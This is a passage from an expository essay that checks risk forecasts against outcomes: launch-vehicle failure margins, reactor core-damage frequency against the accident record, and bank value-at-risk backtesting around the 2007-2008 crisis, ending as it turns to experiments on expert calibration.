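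The multipliers come largely from four launch systems, and the analysts matched them to conditions such as "extreme time pressure" after seeing how each system had turned out. They offer the numbers as an indication of size, not as a rule. But adding no margin is also a judgment, and a less defensible one for a new vehicle. NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel made this argument in its 2014 report about the Space Launch System, a new heavy rocket, and its crew capsule, Orion. It warned that the actual risk could be significantly higher than calculated, especially on early flights, and asked for a "healthy margin" between the calculation and the minimum acceptable level of safety.

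Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, developed a different correction with the same rocket in mind. They looked at the first and second flights of new or heavily modified American launch vehicles since 1980, counting only developers with at least five earlier successes. Of 151 launches, 15 failed, or 1 in 10. Ordinary risk assessments miss much of this, they argue, because they describe a mature vehicle whose design errors and assembly mistakes have already come to light. Their estimate blends the two:

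*p* = (1 − *f*)*p*₀ + *f p*ₑ,

where *p*₀ is the risk from the ordinary assessment, *p*ₑ is the historical risk of early flights, and *f* is the share of the early risk that testing and proven parts have not removed. If an assessment gives 1 in 500 and history gives 1 in 10, an entirely new design (*f* = 1) gets 1 in 10. Cross and Vesely give an upper-stage engine with a good flight history an *f* of 0.12, and at that value the blend is about 1 in 73, still seven times the assessment's figure. The weakness is that someone has to choose *f*, which gives optimism a way back in. The historical rate also counts lost missions, most of them without people aboard, and a crew may survive a failed launch if the capsule can escape.

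NASA's interest in early failures extended to the private companies it hired to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. For that program, *A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling Using the SpaceX Falcon 9* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2016) modeled how one such rocket's reliability grows with experience. The two proposals differ most on how soon a vehicle's margin can be dropped. In Cross and Vesely's example, a new rocket's estimated risk falls from 1 in 7 before its first flight to 1 in 75 after ten successes, at which point they treat it as mature. Benjamin and colleagues would keep some margin until a system has flown about 125 times and its risk has leveled off, a threshold they based partly on the shuttle. NASA would have dropped the shuttle's margin well before losing Challenger on the program's 25th flight if it had followed the ten-flight standard, but would still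 have had a margin when it lost Columbia on the 113th if it had followed the 125-flight one.

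## Predicted and observed rates of reactor core damage

Shuttle analysts had 135 flights to check their risk estimates against. Commercial power reactors have run for more than 20,000 reactor-years, which allows only a weak test of a predicted core damage frequency of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year.

That prediction comes from WASH-1400, the American study of 1975. Benjamin and colleagues compared it with about 15,000 reactor-years of worldwide operation, which included the core melts at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The expected number of accidents, *λ*, is 15,000/20,000, or 0.75. If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of exactly *k* of them is

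*λ*^*k* × e^(−*λ*) / *k*!

This gives a 47 percent chance of no accidents, 35 percent of one, 13 percent of two and about 4 percent of three or more. The observed rate, 1 in 5,000, is four times the predicted rate.

The three accidents damaged five reactor cores, three of them at Fukushima. The same formula gives a probability of about 0.1 percent for five or more damaged cores, but it assumes that cores melt independently. One tsunami caused all three Fukushima melts, so the second and third added little evidence about how often such accidents begin. The average rate still counts all five melts, which gives one per 3,000 reactor-years, because a shared cause clusters melts without changing their average number. The uncertainty in that rate is much closer to what three independent events would give than to what five would.

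By January 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had counted 20,551 reactor-years. At the predicted rate of 1 accident in 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number of accidents is 1.03. The chance of three or more rises to about 9 percent, and the chance of five or more is 0.4 percent. The years without another accident since Fukushima have weakened the evidence against the prediction but have not eliminated it.

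The observed rate of 1 in 5,000 lies within the study's range of 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000. If that range expresses uncertainty about a single rate shared by all reactors, the chance of three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years was about 15 percent, compared with 4 percent using the middle figure alone. The record therefore counts more against people who quoted the middle figure as fact than against the full forecast.

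Lower estimates fit the accident record much worse. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) reports that international guidelines call for a core damage frequency of no more than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year at old plants and 1 in 100,000 at new ones. The chance of three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would have been 19 percent if every reactor had exactly met the first limit, and 0.05 percent if every reactor had exactly met the second.

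### Which accidents and which years

The answer changes a great deal with the choice of accidents and reactors to count.

| What to count | Reactor-years | Expected at 1 in 20,000 | Observed | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three accidents, as of 2014 | 15,000 | 0.75 | 3 | 4 percent |
| All three, to January 2026 | 20,551 | 1.03 | 3 | 9 percent |
| Without Chernobyl, to January 2026 | 20,551 | 1.03 | 2 | 27 percent |
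| The first 4,000 reactor-years | 4,000 | 0.20 | 2 | 2 percent |
| Everything after those | 16,551 | 0.83 | 1 | 56 percent |
| American reactors only, as of 2018 | 4,300 | 0.22 | 1 | 19 percent |

No American power plant had a reactor like Chernobyl's, and WASH-1400 made no claim about it. A test of that study should therefore exclude Chernobyl and the operating years of similar Soviet reactors, which would lower the 27 percent slightly. Chernobyl should still count in judging whether the world's nuclear industry was too confident. Fukushima belongs in both assessments because its reactors were of the same family as one of the two that WASH-1400 modeled.

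Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the true risk in 1975 was 4 to 10 times the study's figure. The factor of 10 comes from the first 4,000 reactor-years, which included both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Treating the early years separately is reasonable because plants changed so much afterward, but a count that stops soon after an accident tends to exaggerate the rate. The later years fit the prediction very well.

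They also sort the accidents by cause and conclude that only Fukushima came from a known risk. On that count, known risks produced one core melt in 15,000 reactor-years, close to the study's prediction, and the excess came from scenarios the study had omitted. They concede that some would call Fukushima an underappreciated risk too, but reply that nobody can rule out that it was simply a very rare event. Counting it as a known risk is generous to the study, whose team had dismissed tidal waves as negligible.

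Other tallies count different accidents. Before Fukushima, the British engineering body IMechE put the rate at about 1 in 4,600 by counting Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and Windscale, a British reactor that caught fire in 1957. Windscale was an odd choice for a tally of power reactors because it made plutonium for weapons. The industry's World Nuclear Association, in *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, counts only Chernobyl and Fukushima as major accidents in over 20,000 reactor-years. Omitting Three Mile Island makes sense in a list of accidents that harmed the public, but a comparison with the predicted frequency of core damage should include it because its core was damaged.

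Most tallies also omit two small early reactors in which some fuel melted, Enrico Fermi in Michigan in 1966 and Lucens in Switzerland in 1969. Both are on the IAEA's list of power reactors. Omitting them is defensible because WASH-1400 dealt with large commercial plants, but analysts should then also exclude the operating years of small reactors.

### The dispute of 1981

Gerald Lellouche of the Electric Power Research Institute, a defender of the study, made the first attempt to test the prediction this way in 1981, two years after Three Mile Island. In *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction*, he pooled the records of American and foreign light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water, with those of the US Navy's reactors. He concluded that the study's median could be too low by no more than a factor of 4.

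Lellouche and his critic both counted no core melts. Engineers first got a camera into Three Mile Island's damaged core in 1982 and learned only later how much of it had melted.

A record without accidents puts only a loose upper limit on the accident rate. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of *T* reactor-years with no accident is e^(−*rT*), which falls to 5 percent when *r* is about 3/*T*. By this rule, excluding a rate four times the predicted one would take 15,000 reactor-years without a core melt, and the world's commercial plants had run for fewer than 4,000. Lellouche supported his tighter limit by projecting the record forward to 2000.

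In *Comments on "WASH-1400"* (1981), Gareth Parry replied that such a projection could show only that the prediction was consistent with the assumed future, not that it was right. He also objected to treating every plant as equally risky, because part of the study's error range described real differences between plants.

Lellouche agreed that the plants were probably not identical, but he defended the assumption as the simplest available and suggested that differences between components might average out. In another letter dated the same day, he reported that his limit held only at lower confidence levels. At 95 percent confidence, the possible error was a factor of about 9, though he thought this very pessimistic because it implied about 16 core melts. The fourfold gap in the later record is as large as the maximum error he first gave.

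### Estimates from near misses

Core melts are so rare that their frequency is hard to estimate from ten years of operation, but plants report thousands of lesser failures. The Lewis panel had recommended analyzing these failures, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory did so for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, Minarick and Kukielka (1982) screened about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979, examined 529 in detail and identified 169 precursors, meaning events that could have been part of a sequence leading to severe core damage.

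For each precursor, the analysts estimated the chance that it would have ended in core damage. At Maine Yankee in February 1973, for example, ice on the stems kept two valves from opening properly during a test. Both valves supplied pumps that would be needed after a leak. There was no leak, so the analysts had to estimate how likely one was during the fault, which they assumed lasted 360 hours, and how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail. They then added up the probabilities for the significant precursors and divided the total by the 432 reactor-years in the sample.

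The estimated rate was 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, or 34 to 90 times WASH-1400's rate for core melts. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since a core can suffer severe damage without melting. At the upper figure, the probabilities add up to about 1.9 accidents. Three Mile Island contributed 1 because it had happened, and all the other precursors together contributed about 0.9. The largest of those were the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry and a 1978 incident at Rancho Seco in California, where a dropped light bulb cut power to instruments.

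Most of the failure rates for individual systems were within a factor of 10 of WASH-1400's. In *Interim Research Information Letter 136*, a memorandum on the program, Minogue (1983) attributed the significant differences in the predictions to common-cause failures, subtle interactions that risk assessments could not yet model, and the general uncertainty of the method. This fits the pattern in the accidents, where analysts estimated the failure of single parts more accurately than they predicted how the parts would fail together.

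The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) answered that the estimate was thirty times too high. According to Minogue, INPO gave operators more credit for improvising and repairing equipment, and rejected some precursors as irrelevant. How much credit operators deserve is a judgment open to fair dispute. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety, ACRS (1983), recorded in minutes of a February 1983 meeting that where Oak Ridge had assumed no quick repair was possible, INPO put the chance of failing to make one at 50, 10 or even 1 percent.

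Two of INPO's other changes are harder to defend. It extended the operating years into 1982 without adding the precursors from those years, which would lower any rate. It also allowed for repairs made after Three Mile Island, although the Oak Ridge figure described the risk before those repairs. Even so, dividing Oak Ridge's range by thirty gives 1 in 18,000 to 1 in 6,700, which is no lower than WASH-1400's estimate.

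Oak Ridge's estimate also had faults. The method weighted every other event by its probability of leading to core damage but counted Three Mile Island as a full accident, even though the stuck valve could have closed. An NRC reviewer told the committee that this biased the total upward. Minarick said that a better treatment of linked failures might cut the estimate to a third. Other errors biased the estimate downward. When the analysts rechecked a tenth of the reports, they found four precursors they had missed. They had also failed to recognize the importance of the 1977 Davis-Besse incident, which closely resembled Three Mile Island, because the plant's report gave too little detail about how the operators had cut back the emergency cooling.

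Science Applications, the contractor that had done much of the work, appointed a separate team to review it. In *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*, Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983) considered the method good for ranking events but warned against treating the total as an absolute accident rate. They thought a direct comparison with one plant's risk assessment had no meaning in itself.

Plant risk assessments published up to early 1983 gave a second reason to doubt the WASH-1400 estimate of 1 in 20,000. Minogue gives their average as about 1 in 3,300, roughly six times as high, and they used the same kind of calculation as WASH-1400 without relying on the count of accidents. He thought this average was consistent with the precursor estimate, which Oak Ridge had revised to between 1.3 and 3.5 per 1,000, if one left out Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco. Leaving out the three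 worst events is reasonable for judging the plants after repairs, but it cannot show that the earlier estimates were sound.

The rate seems to have fallen. For 1980 and 1981, Minogue reported a preliminary figure of about 1 in 4,000. The second precursor report, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, also found a reduction, although not every component was statistically significant. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, one of whom worked at a Swiss nuclear plant, later applied the near-miss method to a much longer record.

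| Region | Estimate without its major accident | Estimate with it |
|---|---|---|
| United States, all years | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 2,100 |
| United States, from 1980 | 1 in 17,000 | |
| Northern and western Europe, and Canada | 1 in 9,100 | |
| Japan, South Korea and India | 1 in 7,100 | 1 in 740 |
| Eastern Europe, including Russia | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 1,100 |

Outside the United States these figures are very rough, because the analysts converted official severity scores into probabilities. For American plants, they found that the figures fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, and they thought recent precursors supported the plants' own estimates of below 1 in 10,000. This is the best evidence that the gap between prediction and experience has narrowed. But the probability assigned to a near miss comes from a risk model, so a scenario missing from the model can distort both the precursor-based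 figure and the plants' estimates in the same direction. The analysts cite an NRC finding that its models did not capture 30 percent of the significant American precursors between 2000 and 2010.

### Frequency and cost

A falling accident rate does not guarantee a falling total cost. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, began with the same count of core melts but considered it too small for broad conclusions. They turned to a database of 99 nuclear incidents between 1952 and 2009 that had killed someone or caused at least $50,000 in damage. The losses followed a power law,

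Pr(loss ≥ *S*) = *C*/*S*^*μ*,

with *μ* about 0.7. On such a curve a loss ten times as large is only five times as rare. The curve from WASH-1400 falls away much faster, and for losses above a billion dollars they found it too low by a factor of about 100.

They explained the difference with a simple model in which each stage of an accident has a probability *β* of leading to another, which adds *Λ* times as much damage. For large losses, the exponent is |ln *β*|/ln *Λ*. Fitting the predicted curve gave *β* = 0.90 and *Λ* = 1.05, and fitting the actual losses gave 0.95 and 1.10. These small changes lower the exponent from about 2.2 to 0.5, so a tenfold larger loss is only 3 or 4 times as rare, instead of about 140 times. The model illustrates how slight optimism about stopping an accident can make large losses seem much rarer than they are, but a good fit does not prove that accidents develop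 this way.

The hundredfold gap is also weaker evidence than it sounds. The database drew heavily on press reports and covered several kinds of nuclear facility. Its losses included damaged equipment and lost production, so a billion-dollar loss can occur without a core melt or any harm to the public. Sornette and colleagues called the data too unreliable for policy recommendations.

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) used a database of 174 events and found that the rate of events costing at least $20 million had fallen since the 1970s, to 2 or 3 per 1,000 reactors a year. The median cost of such an event dropped from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterward, but the largest losses became more extreme. Fukushima alone accounted for nearly 60 percent of the total damage in the database.

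A 2015 model gave a 50 percent chance of another loss at least as large as Fukushima's within 50 years. For the 388 reactors it assumed, that is about 1 in 28,000 per reactor-year. WASH-1400 gave a similar rate, but for all core melts, most of which it predicted would do little harm outside the plant. The 2015 estimate depends heavily on Fukushima and the few other very large losses, and the paper acknowledged "tremendous estimation uncertainty".

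Expected cost is just as hard to estimate. Their model gives an average worldwide loss of about $1.5 billion a year if no accident can cost more than Fukushima, and about $5.5 billion if the limit is ten times higher. The 2018 study by Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues assumed a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 and an average cost of $100 billion, or roughly $4 billion a year for the same 388 reactors. Although the two papers nearly agree on the average, they leave opposite impressions. The earlier paper compared such losses with the price of a new nuclear plant every year. The later one spread them over the electricity produced, at about 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, and described the cost as similar to that of wind and solar accidents and damage.

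### Whether a worldwide average tests anything

Defenders of risk assessment raise serious objections to these comparisons. Each estimate describes one plant's equipment, staff and site at one time. Owners changed plants after every major accident, so the reactors that produced the accident record no longer exist in the same form. Many assessments also covered only faults that began inside the plant during normal operation, so their totals excluded the risk from tsunamis. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette report these arguments but reject the conclusion that nuclear risk is unknowable. They point out that insurers routinely find stable patterns among people and firms that learn from their accidents.

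A worldwide average rate of core damage can be wrong for almost every reactor it covers. Suppose that one plant in twenty is on a bad site and has a 1 in 500 risk of core damage each year, while the rest have a risk of 1 in 100,000. The average is about 1 in 9,100, which is far too low for the plants on bad sites and far too high for the others. The October 2026 paper *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, which uses reactor statistics to discuss space habitats, also warns against pooling unlike designs or linked facilities to obtain a statistical limit.

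Estimates for different plants can still be tested as a group, because the expected number of accidents is the sum of the individual probabilities, even when they are unequal. The fairest test would add up the estimates in force at every plant in every year and compare the total with the number of accidents that occurred. WASH-1400 also extended results from two plants to a hundred, which weakens any defense of its estimates based on differences between plants. In 1981 the study's defender pooled the plants, and his critic objected.

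Better training and equipment after Three Mile Island are good reasons to expect a lower rate from then on, but they do not make the earlier estimates more accurate. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues note that most existing reactors belong to one generation, come from a few manufacturers and face similar hazards. Every major accident also had a forerunner somewhere else, which suggests that plants are similar enough to compare.

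The count of core melts is enough to reject 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year as an average for all reactors over the whole period, but not to determine whether today's average is nearer 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 20,000. No core melt has occurred in the roughly 5,500 reactor-years since the total reached 15,000. The chance of this was 33 percent at the higher rate and 76 percent at the lower, which favors the lower rate by only about two to one. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 20,000 would take about 60,000 reactor-years without a core melt. The 415 reactors now operating would need some 145 years to accumulate that many, and few if any of them would still be running by then.

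## Banks' value-at-risk forecasts tested against their daily losses

Large banks can check their risk forecasts much sooner than reactor operators can, because they make a new forecast every trading day and learn the next day whether it held. The forecast, called value-at-risk (VaR), is the loss that a bank expects its trading portfolio not to exceed on a stated share of days, usually 99 percent. A day with a larger loss is called an exception, and comparing forecasts with results is called backtesting. A single bank makes about 250 forecasts a year, so it soon has enough to measure its calibration.

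### How banks calculate the forecast

Most banks use historical simulation, which Berkowitz, Christoffersen and Pelletier describe as the industry standard in *Evaluating Value-at-Risk Models with Desk-Level Data* (2007). The bank calculates what today's holdings would have gained or lost on each day of the recent past. Suppose it holds $100 million of shares and $50 million of bonds. If shares fell 2 percent and bonds rose 0.4 percent on one past day, the bank would have lost $2 million on shares and gained $0.2 million on bonds, a net loss of $1.8 million. It repeats this for 500 past days and ranks the results. If the five largest losses are $8.0, $4.1, $3.0, $2.6 and $2.3 million, the 99 percent VaR is the fifth largest, $2.3 million, because five days are 1 percent of 500. A real bank does the same with thousands of prices and interest rates.

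The VaR figure depends heavily on which 500 days the bank uses. If markets had been half as volatile over those days, every loss in the list would be half as large, and VaR would be $1.15 million for the same holdings. If volatility then doubled and daily results followed a bell curve, losses would exceed the forecast on about 1 day in 8, instead of 1 in 100.

The Swiss bank UBS tried to avoid this problem by using five years of data. UBS explained in its 2007 annual report that a period that long was likely to include both high and low volatility. For American mortgage securities, it evidently did not include enough high volatility. Marcel Rohner, the bank's chief executive, blamed its unusually large losses on big holdings in a market that "has for many years had low volatility", according to *UBS expects subprime losses of $680 million in third quarter*.

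### Counting exceptions

A bank that reports VaR at the 99 percent level should expect 2.5 exceptions in 250 days, or about 0.6 a quarter. Some American banks report it at the 95 percent level and should expect about three a quarter. *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season* (2007), a trade article, gives the counts for the third quarter of 2007, when the market for risky subprime mortgages was collapsing. The last column below assumes 63 trading days and independent exceptions.

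| Bank | VaR level | Expected exceptions | Actual exceptions | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | 99 percent | 0.6 | 16 | about 2 in a billion billion |
| Credit Suisse | 99 percent | 0.6 | 7 | 1 in 300,000 |
| Bear Stearns | 95 percent | 3.2 | 10 | 1 in 900 |
| Goldman Sachs | 95 percent | 3.2 | 5 | 21 percent |
| Lehman Brothers | 95 percent | 3.2 | 3 | 62 percent |

UBS's 16 exceptions were its first since 1998. With accurate forecasts, it would have had about 21 between the start of 1999 and the middle of 2007, and the chance of none would have been about 1 in 2 billion. Its forecasts had been much too high for years before they became much too low. Over the whole period, UBS had 16 exceptions in about 2,200 days, a rate of 0.7 percent, so the two errors nearly cancel.

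An average exception rate near 1 percent is therefore not enough to show that a model works. Berkowitz and colleagues point out that exceptions should also be unpredictable. If anything the bank knew the day before would have helped predict an exception, the bank should have used it in the forecast.

Regulators test VaR models mainly by counting exceptions, the days when a bank's loss exceeds its VaR. In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the international standard-setter, issued rules that let banks use their own VaR models to calculate the capital they must hold against trading losses. The requirement is normally three times the ten-day VaR. The multiplier stays at 3 for banks with up to four exceptions in 250 days (the green zone), rises in steps from 3.4 to 3.85 for five to nine (the yellow zone), and is 4 for ten or more (the red zone). UBS had enough exceptions in one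 quarter to reach the red zone. More recently, it had three exceptions on positions inherited from Credit Suisse, two short of a higher multiplier, according to *UBS logs three VAR breaches on legacy Credit Suisse positions*.

An accurate model has an 11 percent chance of five or more exceptions in a year and only a 0.03 percent chance of ten or more, so accurate models rarely land in the red zone. But the test often misses moderate errors. A model with a true exception rate of 2 percent, twice the intended rate, would still land in the green zone 44 percent of the time. The test also treats four exceptions in one week the same as four spread over a year.

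Lehman had almost exactly the number of exceptions a good model would produce, three, and went bankrupt a year later. *Exceptions to the rule* concludes from the crisis that exceptions cannot predict bank failures. VaR covers one day's losses on traded positions, but a bank can fail because its lenders pull out or because it loses money elsewhere.

### Five American banks before and during the crisis

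The best test is O'Brien and Szerszen's *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (2014), which uses confidential data that banks gave to the Federal Reserve. It compares the daily trading revenues of five large American banks with their 99 percent VaR forecasts, from the early 2000s through the financial crisis, which it dates from June 2007. The last two columns show each bank's average VaR as a percentage of the loss it exceeded on 1 percent of days, so an accurate forecast would be near 100 percent.

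| Bank | Exception rate before | Exception rate in crisis | VaR as share of actual 1 percent loss, before | Same, in crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 percent | 4.0 percent | 184 percent | 62 percent |
| 2 | 0 | 10.0 percent | 227 percent | 8 percent |
| 3 | 0.1 percent | 3.4 percent | 180 percent | 78 percent |
| 4 | 0 | 5.1 percent | 349 percent | 30 percent |
| 5 | | 2.7 percent | | 53 percent |

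Over the full period, exception rates at four of the five banks did not differ significantly from 1 percent. But nearly all the exceptions came during the crisis, and the tests strongly rejected independence at every bank.

The forecasts looked more cautious before the crisis than they were, because daily revenue included fees, commissions and interest, which are usually positive, while VaR covered only changes in the value of the bank's positions. With this income included, the banks lost money on only 8 to 17 percent of days before the crisis. During the crisis, the forecasts understated trading risk by even more than the exception rates suggest. Basel rules that took effect in 2013 removed fees, commissions and interest from the comparison.

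A 2002 study by O'Brien and Jeremy Berkowitz had already found this pattern at six large American banks from 1998 to 2000. The banks' forecasts were too cautious overall, but losses that exceeded the forecasts bunched together after Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998. Later studies of Canadian, European and American banks also found that forecasts were too cautious in the years up to early 2007. Anyone who had read only the results for calm years could reasonably have concluded that banks overstated their risks.

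### Why the exceptions came in clusters

Volatile days tend to follow volatile days, but the banks' forecasts adjusted slowly. The five banks used between one and five years of past prices, about three years on average, and the data were typically a month out of date. With three years of data, or about 750 trading days, the 99 percent VaR is roughly the eighth-largest loss. A new extreme loss moves each smaller loss down one place, so the forecast barely changes. Campbell, in *The risk of value-at-risk*, reports that VaR at the world's leading banks rose most sharply in the last quarter of 2008, more than a year after the financial crisis began.

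A faster method, known as GARCH, updates the forecast of volatility every day:

*σ*ₜ² = *b*₀ + *b*₁*σ*ₜ₋₁² + *b*₂*ε*ₜ₋₁²

Here *σ*ₜ is the volatility forecast for day *t*, *ε*ₜ₋₁ is the previous day's surprise gain or loss, and the analyst estimates the three *b*'s from past data. With invented values of 0.01, 0.90 and 0.09 for the *b*'s, and volatility starting at 1, a surprise loss of 4 raises the next day's forecast to about 1.5, whereas a forecast from historical simulation would hardly have changed.

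O'Brien and Szerszen applied GARCH to each bank's past revenues, using only data from before each forecast. During the crisis, these forecasts had fewer exceptions than the banks' own, and the exceptions showed little sign of clustering. Slow adjustment therefore explains the clusters but not the whole shortfall, because the GARCH forecasts still had exceptions on significantly more than 1 percent of days. They also rose too much after single large losses, and a forecast based on total revenue does not show which of a bank's positions are dangerous.

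### The "25-standard deviation" moves

In August 2007 David Viniar, Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, explained why one of the firm's hedge funds had lost 27 percent of its value that year. He said it had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". A standard deviation measures how widely daily results usually spread around their average. Commentators repeated that such moves should happen once in 100,000 years.

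Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, worked out the correct figure for a bell curve, or normal distribution. For large *k*, the chance of a loss at least *k* standard deviations from the average is approximately

e^(−*k*²/2) / (*k*√(2π)).

Because *k* is squared in the exponent, the chance of a loss of *k* standard deviations falls very quickly as *k* grows. A 2-standard-deviation loss should occur on one day in 44, a 4-standard-deviation loss once in 126 years and a 7-standard-deviation loss once in about 3 billion years. The Bank of England's *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test* gives 13.7 billion years, roughly the age of the universe, for a 7.26-standard-deviation loss. A 25-standard-deviation loss should occur once in about 10¹³⁵ years, so the popular figure of 100,000 years was too small by a factor of about 10¹³⁰.

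The figure of 10¹³⁵ years is the expected wait for a loss that large if daily results followed a bell curve with the standard deviation Goldman had estimated. It doesn't measure Goldman's luck, though Dowd and colleagues joke that investors must choose between incredibly unlucky managers and incompetent ones. Anyone who had allowed even one chance in a trillion that the assumed bell curve was wrong should have abandoned it after the first such loss.

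Dowd and colleagues also dismiss "fat tails", where extreme days are more common than on a bell curve, on the grounds that the probability would remain negligible even if it were 10¹⁰⁰ times higher. They underrate how much the choice of curve matters. Under Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common fat-tailed curve, a 25-standard-deviation loss comes about once in 300 years. Several such losses in a row would still be extremely unlikely if the days were independent. But if volatility had risen tenfold since the period used for the estimate, each loss would have been only 2.5 of the new standard deviations.

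The remark was also about a hedge fund's market, not Goldman's own VaR. Goldman's five exceptions that quarter were not unusual for VaR at the 95 percent level.

### Losses that VaR did not cover

UBS's largest losses came from securities that had almost no effect on its VaR. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) divides the income from a pool of debts into slices, and the "super senior" slice is the last to bear losses. UBS made CDOs out of mortgage securities, sold the riskier slices and kept many of the super senior ones, whose low yields made them hard to sell. It held about $50 billion of them when the crisis began. According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), UBS wrote off $21.7 billion on them, about half of its $42.8 billion in total write-downs through mid-2008.

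Because these securities had the top credit rating, AAA, UBS treated them as "VaR neutral" and left them out of key internal risk reports. Senior managers also saw holdings only after hedges had been subtracted, including some that covered just the first 2 to 4 percent of losses. The traders were convinced that they could sell the securities at short notice. UBS's risk estimates therefore omitted a collapse in top-rated mortgage securities. A model that adjusted faster or assumed fatter tails would not have helped. A cap on the face value of such holdings would have limited the damage without anyone having to model a collapse, but UBS had no such cap for most business lines.

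Stress tests, which estimate losses in imagined crises, were supposed to cover losses that VaR missed. They were the UBS executive board's main risk tool, but according to the commission, the bank had discarded more severe assumptions as unrealistic.

The commission found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks for larger bonuses, or that risk controllers had deliberately ignored such risks. The commission supervised UBS, so it had some interest in calling the losses an honest mistake, and it conceded that regulators had missed the danger too. But UBS kept adding super senior CDOs in the spring of 2007, and managers considered asking for higher risk limits. These actions are hard to explain unless the managers believed the securities were safe.

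In early 2008 UBS took its American mortgage positions out of VaR, on the grounds that VaR was not "an adequate measure" of the risk in assets it could not readily sell. *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue* reports that this cut the bank's ten-day VaR from 665 million to 306 million Swiss francs. The reason was sound, but anyone who looked only at the VaR figure would have thought that UBS had become much safer. Even without those positions, losses exceeded VaR on 11 days that quarter.

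### A threshold mistaken for a worst case

VaR is the smallest loss among the worst 1 percent of days, and it does not measure how large the other losses might be. If the largest loss in the earlier list had been $30 million instead of $8 million, VaR would still be $2.3 million. At bank 2 in the Federal Reserve study, the worst day's loss exceeded the forecast by 38 times the bank's average crisis VaR.

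UBS's investment bank had an average ten-day VaR of 537 million francs in 2007. Losing that much in every ten-day period of the year would have cost it 13.4 billion francs, but it lost 21.3 billion on American mortgage positions alone. According to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, UBS itself said the investment bank's dependence on VaR had proved "inappropriate".

Good calibration at 99 percent would not have justified confidence about much rarer losses either. A bank that forecast the loss it should exceed on only 1 day in 10,000 would expect 2.5 exceptions in 100 years of trading, so, like the reactor analysts, it would have too little data to test its estimate.

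Defenders of VaR reply that it describes ordinary trading conditions, and that banks should use it alongside stress tests and limits on concentration. Some evidence supports them. O'Brien and Szerszen found that even in the crisis, VaR at three of the five banks helped predict how volatile the next day's revenue would be, and did so better than most of the GARCH forecasts. A bank can therefore use VaR to tell riskier days from safer ones even when the forecast losses are far too high or too low.

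The Basel multiplier also allows for error. Three times a ten-day VaR is about 9.5 times a one-day VaR if the bank scales by the square root of ten, as banks commonly do. Capital of that size would have covered most exceptions, but bank 2's worst daily loss was about four times as large.

### Expected shortfall and the recent record

The Basel Committee decided in 2016 to replace VaR in its capital rules with expected shortfall, the average loss on the days beyond a chosen threshold. In the 500-day example, the average of the five worst losses is $4.0 million. If the worst loss were $30 million, expected shortfall would rise to $8.4 million, but VaR would stay the same. The new rules set the threshold at 97.5 percent and require banks to base the calculation on a period of market stress, so that a few calm years cannot lower the figure.

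Expected shortfall is harder to estimate than VaR because it depends on the size of the rarest losses. O'Brien and Szerszen's estimates for their banks were fairly close to the average loss on exception days before the crisis but much too low during it. Both measures also omit the risk of any position that a bank wrongly treats as riskless.

Delays in adopting the new rules have kept VaR in use. *Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes* (2025) counts exceptions at about three dozen banks operating in the United States. The total never exceeded seven a quarter between the spring of 2020, just after the pandemic crash, and the autumn of 2021. As inflation and interest rates rose, it increased to between 10 and 30 a quarter until early 2023. It later fell to single digits, then reached 15 at the end of 2024.

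If their 99 percent forecasts were accurate, the 36 banks should have had about 23 exceptions a quarter between them. Most quarters had fewer, though the article treats the higher counts as a sign of strained models. Only the peak of 30, in the second quarter of 2022, was clearly above the expected number. Those 30 exceptions came from 14 banks. If they had fallen at random, about 20 banks would have had at least one, so some of the excess probably came from weaknesses in particular banks' models.

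## Experiments on how experts and managers judge failure risk

Most people who estimate the risk of a disaster never find out whether they were right. Experimenters therefore ask for judgments about quantities whose true values they know or will soon measure. They have found several kinds of error, but only some are large enough to explain a disaster estimate that is wrong by a factor of 10.

### Ranges that are too narrow

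The experiment closest to real engineering took place in 1974 on a highway embankment north of Boston. According to *Undrained Deformation Behavior of Partially Consolidated Boston Blue Clay*, the embankment was 40 feet high and had stood on 120 feet of clay since 1968. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned to add fill until the embankment collapsed, and asked seven acknowledged experts how much fill that would take. Each gave a best estimate and a range that he thought had a 50 percent chance of containing the answer.

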